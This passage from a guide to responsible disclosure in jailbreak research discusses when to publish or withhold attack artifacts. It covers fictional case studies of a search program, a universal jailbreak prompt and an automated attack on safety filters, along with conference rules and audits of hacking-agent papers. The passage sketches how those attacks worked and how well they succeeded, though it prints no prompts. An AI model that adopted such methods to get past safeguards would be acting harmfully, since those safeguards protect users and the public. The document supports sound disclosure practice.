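days of exposure. Suppose the authors publish on day 30 and the developer needs 90 days. A template that someone could rebuild in a day adds one day, while a program that takes six weeks to rebuild adds 42. An artifact that nobody could rebuild adds the full 60.

$R$ differs from person to person. An experienced jailbreaker may rebuild the withheld material in an afternoon, while someone who can only paste text may never manage it, but once one person posts a rebuilt copy, everybody can get it. The most useful value of $R$ is therefore the time until a copy is likely to appear in public, which is usually longer than an expert would need to make one privately. The formula also measures days rather than harm, so it gives a month of insults more weight than a day of detailed help with a weapon, even though the weapon help is worse.

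If the added exposure is close to zero, authors should publish the artifact, since withholding it would mainly hurt people who want to check the work. If the exposure is long and the possible harm severe, they should withhold it and arrange for someone to check it in confidence. If a fix is a few weeks away, delaying release until then is better than publishing now or withholding. When the estimates are very uncertain, withholding first is safer, because authors can release a file later but can't take back one they have published.

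### Tools that nobody built as attacks

The same questions apply to software that has nothing to do with jailbreaks. The researcher who marked omissions with "REDACTED" learned this from the program for generating realistic records of AI agents misbehaving. One model wrote a record, a second judged whether it looked real, and the first revised it. On 9 September 2025 the researcher wondered whether a criminal could reuse the first model's prompt, which was due to be published with the rest of the code, and pasted it into a chat window. After two to three hours of changes, the prompt worked reliably as a universal jailbreak on one model.

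The researcher had added the features that made the prompt dangerous simply to get the generator working. A check of the project's purpose would have found nothing wrong, and the researcher discovered the problem only by trying to misuse the tool. Collections of test attacks may well have the same problem, as may programs that run safety tests.

Before releasing such a tool, authors can ask a colleague to spend an afternoon trying to turn it into an attack with a coding agent. If the colleague succeeds, the authors should check which claim needs the dangerous part. A paper about monitors needs realistic records, but it can include them without the prompt that produced them. Other researchers have since found new uses for this generator's records. Keeping the prompt private still has a drawback, because the UK AI Security Institute has used similar generators to test models before release,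 and anyone else who wants one has to build it.

### Three invented cases

The teams below and all their numbers are fictional, but published estimates helped keep the numbers realistic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse and ten minutes to get past those on other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

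| | Search program | Hand-written universal prompt | Automated attack on strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Three academics, five months | One independent researcher, nine hours | Six specialists, four months |
| Target | Two open-weight models | Three live products | Filters protecting two leading models |
| Success rate | 88% and 81% of 200 requests, none about weapons | 92%, 74% and 38% of 150 requests, 30 of them about biological weapons | 80% and 70% of 60 biology questions |
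| Other models | 3% on one commercial service, 0% on three others | 0% on a fourth product | Not tested |
| Rebuild test | An engineer with a coding agent reached 79% in six hours | A colleague rebuilt it from the first draft in a day, but failed in five days after the researcher cut the draft | Two engineers with coding agents failed in three weeks |
| Developers' response | The service blocked the prompts that had worked after eight days | One blocked the prompt after 12 days, one retrained a filter after 50 and one never replied | Both repeated the attack and expect to have better account monitoring after 150 days |

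#### The search program

The academics claim that their program finds jailbreaks with half the queries of earlier programs, and nobody can test that claim without running the program. They publish the code, the full method, the prompts for the open-weight models, the logs and the judge's instructions. They notify the commercial service and withhold the six prompts that worked there until the service has blocked them. For open-weight models $F$ is infinite, so publishing the code adds $R$, which is about six hours for anyone with a coding agent.

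The strongest objection to releasing the code is that it will outlast the models in the paper. Someone could run it next year on a far more capable open-weight model, with requests about weapons that the academics deliberately left out. But next year's coding agents will probably rebuild the program faster than this year's did, so withholding it would not delay such a person much. This reply depends on the result of the rebuild test. If the engineer had failed to rebuild the program, or if it had been the only attack that worked on the best-defended open-weight model available, the academics should have kept the code private and published the method with some details left out.

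#### The hand-written universal prompt

The independent researcher withholds the prompt and cuts its description until the colleague can no longer rebuild the prompt from it. On day 90 the researcher publishes the success rates, a table with one row per attempt and no text, and a commitment to the full archive. By then, an AI safety institute has run the prompt on all 150 requests. The paper states that the third developer never replied and gives the dates of the messages sent to it.

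The prompt still works on that developer's product, and nobody knows when it will stop. Publishing it would let anyone paste it for at least five days, and probably many more. It would most help people who couldn't write it themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help plan attacks, so people other than researchers might well copy a working prompt.

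The researcher also notifies the fourth developer, since its next model may be less resistant. Frontier Model Forum members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have an arrangement to share information about such weaknesses, but a researcher can't rely on a report to one member reaching the others. The FLARE-AI reporting tool delivers reports to only a few organisations so far, according to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, so sending four separate messages is safer.

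The paper's main claim is only that one prompt defeated three products on certain dates, and the institute's test covers exactly that. This answers an objection critics could fairly raise, that readers have to trust one person who has shown them almost nothing. The test doesn't cover the researcher's explanation of why the prompt works, which readers can't examine, so the paper should present that explanation as a guess. If no institute had agreed to run the test, the researcher should have claimed only what the two responsive developers confirmed.

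#### The automated attack

This case resembles the UK AI Security Institute's attack on classifiers. The specialists withhold the program, the strings it found and the techniques that made it fast. They publish the central idea after 150 days, when both developers expect to have better account monitoring. The paper includes a complete experiment on a harmless test classifier built from an open-weight model, so readers can repeat it years later. A government institute repeats the attack on the real filters.

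The best objection here is that the paper shouldn't be published at all. Both developers already know about the attack, no quick patch exists, and the filters protect against some of the worst misuse. USENIX tells authors in the ethics guidelines for its Security Symposium, a leading security conference, that dropping a study or keeping a finished one private can be the right choice.

The specialists reply that other companies use similar filters and need to know what such an attack looks like. But those companies mainly need the warning signs, which the specialists can publish at once without describing the algorithm. The algorithm mostly helps academics who design new defences. That benefit is real but slower, so the algorithm can wait until the monitoring is in place. If the monitoring is late, the algorithm should be delayed too, and the team and the institute should fix a date to review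 the decision. Authors who can't name a defender who would use the algorithm should leave it out.

### What the security conferences require

Authors who submit to a security conference have less freedom than these fictional teams. The rules differ among the four leading conferences, which are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, ACM CCS and NDSS.

| Conference | Discussion of ethics | Artifacts | Telling developers about a flaw |
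|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Compulsory | Due with the paper, with an explanation for anything missing | Immediately, unless the authors make a convincing case for another date |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Recommended | Due three days after the paper; reviewers may see items that will stay private | No separate rule, but the call refers authors to the 2026 guidelines |
| IEEE 2026 | Compulsory | Optional but recommended | By the deadline for replying to reviewers |
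| IEEE 2027 | Compulsory, and papers on new attacks must discuss possible harm | Optional but recommended | By the deadline for replying to reviewers |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Compulsory if the paper raises ethical concerns | Due three days after the paper, with reasons for anything missing | Follows the USENIX guidelines for 2026 |
| NDSS 2027 | Optional | Optional but recommended | Authors should report a serious flaw or at least discuss their plan to do so |

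USENIX and CCS expect authors to explain a missing artifact. CCS accepts deployment risk as a reason for withholding an attack, but encourages authors to supply partial, synthetic or redacted versions so that reviewers can still judge the method. CCS reviewers may mark a paper down if a claim depends on something they can't see and the authors haven't justified its absence. USENIX expects authors who withhold one sensitive part to share everything else, and under its 2026 call for artifacts it will reject even accepted papers that fail to do so without a good reason.

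In 2026 USENIX let authors withhold an attack to prevent its misuse before defences were in place. This reason fits a prompt that a company will block next month better than an attack that nobody expects to patch. The 2027 call uses the broader term "adversarial risk", which covers both.

USENIX's 2026 rules also made acceptance conditional on the continued public availability of any artifact that authors supplied for review. Taken literally, this rule required authors who let reviewers see a live jailbreak to publish it. For 2027, authors can give reviewers an artifact and state in the paper's compulsory "Open Science" appendix that it will stay private. They have to share it through an anonymous link that doesn't track visitors, so they won't know who has opened it. Encrypting the file and putting the password in the submission form would reduce the risk of a leak.

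The disclosure rules limit how long authors can keep a finding from the developer. The IEEE rules require them to tell the developer within a few months of submission, with more time only in exceptional cases. It is better to tell the developer before submitting. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) discusses the dilemma of a reviewer who learns from a confidential manuscript about a serious flaw in their own employer's product. The reviewer avoids this dilemma if the authors have already notified the company.

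Publication dates can help with an embargo. USENIX publishes first-round papers months before the conference, but authors can ask it to wait until opening day. The next conference opens on 11 August 2027. IEEE publishes accepted papers as soon as authors submit the final version, so authors who need a longer embargo have to plan it before submission.

Authors can't justify a release by pointing to an earlier paper that did the same. The USENIX guidelines for 2026 say that what was ethical in the past may no longer be, because technology and knowledge change.

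Some researchers doubt that compulsory sections change much. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), examined 99 calls for papers and interviewed 20 members of the field. They report that USENIX rejected over 20% of papers in its first round for 2025, mainly because ethics sections were missing. Interviewees complained that rules differ between conferences and change every year. The table supports the second complaint, since USENIX made its ethics appendix voluntary again after two years. Several interviewees also warned that too much regulation would lead authors to have a chatbot write the section.

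These rules also miss a lot of jailbreak research because, as Lent and colleagues note, many papers on attacks appear only as preprints, where no reviewer asks about withheld artifacts.

### What authors report in practice

The most detailed evidence on release decisions comes from a neighbouring field. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited 54 papers about AI hacking agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out attacks on computer systems. Researchers who build these agents face a choice similar to that of jailbreak researchers, because anyone with the code can use it to attack a new victim.

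Of the 54 papers, 39% released their code and another 11% printed the attack prompts without the full code. Only 7% withheld or gated their material for stated security reasons. The remaining 43% didn't mention whether the code was available, so readers can't tell whether those authors held it back as a precaution, meant to publish it later or never thought about it.

Happe and Cito found that 57% of the papers acknowledged that both criminals and defenders could use the work, but only 15% described a concrete measure against criminal use, such as reporting a flaw, restricting access or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. By contrast, 91% described precautions that protected the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated network. Only four papers weighed the harms against the benefits and explained the decision to publish.

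Half of the papers released neither code nor prompts, and in that group withholding was the only concrete protective measure. If generic security advice also counts, 26% of these papers reported some protection beyond withholding, compared with 41% of those that released code or prompts. The gap is only four papers, with 27 in each group, so it may be due to chance. Most of the papers that withheld both gave no reason for doing so. Still, the figures are a reason to doubt that keeping code private completes an author's duties. If an attack is easy to rebuild, withholding the code does not protect people who run the systems at risk.

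In nine of the papers, researchers bypassed a model's safety rules to make the agent work, and none of these papers reported telling the model's developer. This is the part of the audit closest to jailbreak research. Three other papers reported telling developers about dangerous abilities the researchers had seen. The audit measures only what was written in the papers, so some researchers may have sent a report without mentioning it. Happe coded the papers, two AI models repeated the coding as a check, and both authors reviewed the disagreements.

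Lent and colleagues found similar gaps in 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, where neither limiting harm nor notifying developers was common. Neither audit measured jailbreak papers as a group, so it is unknown how common these gaps are among them.

### What a release statement must say

A release statement is a short section, usually half a page to a page, that tells readers what the authors published, what they kept back and why. It should cover the following:

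- Every artifact the study produced, with a link to it or a note that the authors withheld it.
- The reason for withholding each item, and the date or event that would lead the authors to release it.
- The claims that readers can't check without the withheld items, and any substitute, such as an independent test or a commitment.
- The developers the authors notified, the dates, the replies, and what each developer changed.
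- The latest date on which the authors tested the attack on current models.
- Who tried to rebuild the attack from the published material, with which tools, for how long and with what result.
- The terms of access to anything gated, with an address for applications.
- The harm that could still follow from publication, and why the authors decided to publish anyway.

For the last item, authors should name the people who might be affected. The worked examples in *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) can help. Happe and Cito's checklist also includes explaining how better models would change the assessment, which the conference rules they studied don't require. Only two of the 54 papers they studied acknowledged that improved models would make their own tool more dangerous. A jailbreak that gets a vague answer this year may get a usable one next year, so an author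 who publishes a reusable template because today's answers are poor should state that reason and set a date to reassess it.

The researcher in the second invented case might write:

> The author withholds the prompt and the way it combines published techniques, because the prompt still worked on Developer C's product on 28 May 2026. The paper's website has the scores of all 600 attempts, the judge's instructions and a cryptographic commitment to the full archive. Institute X ran the prompt on all 150 requests and publishes its own results. Without the prompt, readers cannot test the explanation of why it works. All four developers received the prompt on 2 March 2026. Developer A blocked it by 14 March, Developer B retrained a filter by 21 April, and Developer C did not answer four messages. In May, a colleague with a current coding agent spent five days trying to rebuild the prompt from this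 paper and failed. Safety institutes, affected developers and researchers with a referee may request the withheld material at the address below, which a university library also monitors, and will get an answer within 15 working days. The author accepts that publishing the success rates may draw attackers to Developer C's product, because customers need to know about the weakness. The author will review this decision on 31 May 2027.

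The statement includes the dates and reasons, so a critic can argue that 90 days was too short or that the success rate for Developer C's product should have stayed private.

### Faults to look for before publishing

Many faults come from files the authors forgot about. Before release, somebody who didn't write the paper should search everything for fragments of the withheld prompts, including:

- screenshots and figures, which a text search misses
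- conversation logs, as in Owiredu-Ashley's study
- model answers that quote or paraphrase the prompt
- the judge's instructions, which may contain example attacks
- earlier versions in a code repository, which stay readable after the authors delete the file
- black boxes in a PDF, which may cover the text without removing it
- the paper's source files, which some preprint servers let anyone download, along with any passages the authors commented out.

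An appendix can also undo a gate, as it did for Yu and colleagues.

Other faults lie in the wording. Some authors offer material on request but give no contact address. Readers can't tell from "We followed responsible disclosure" how many companies the authors contacted or whether any replied. Some authors say they withheld details "for safety" when they have published the code that regenerates them. Reviewers can catch this by asking whom the omission would stop, and a good statement should already include the answer.
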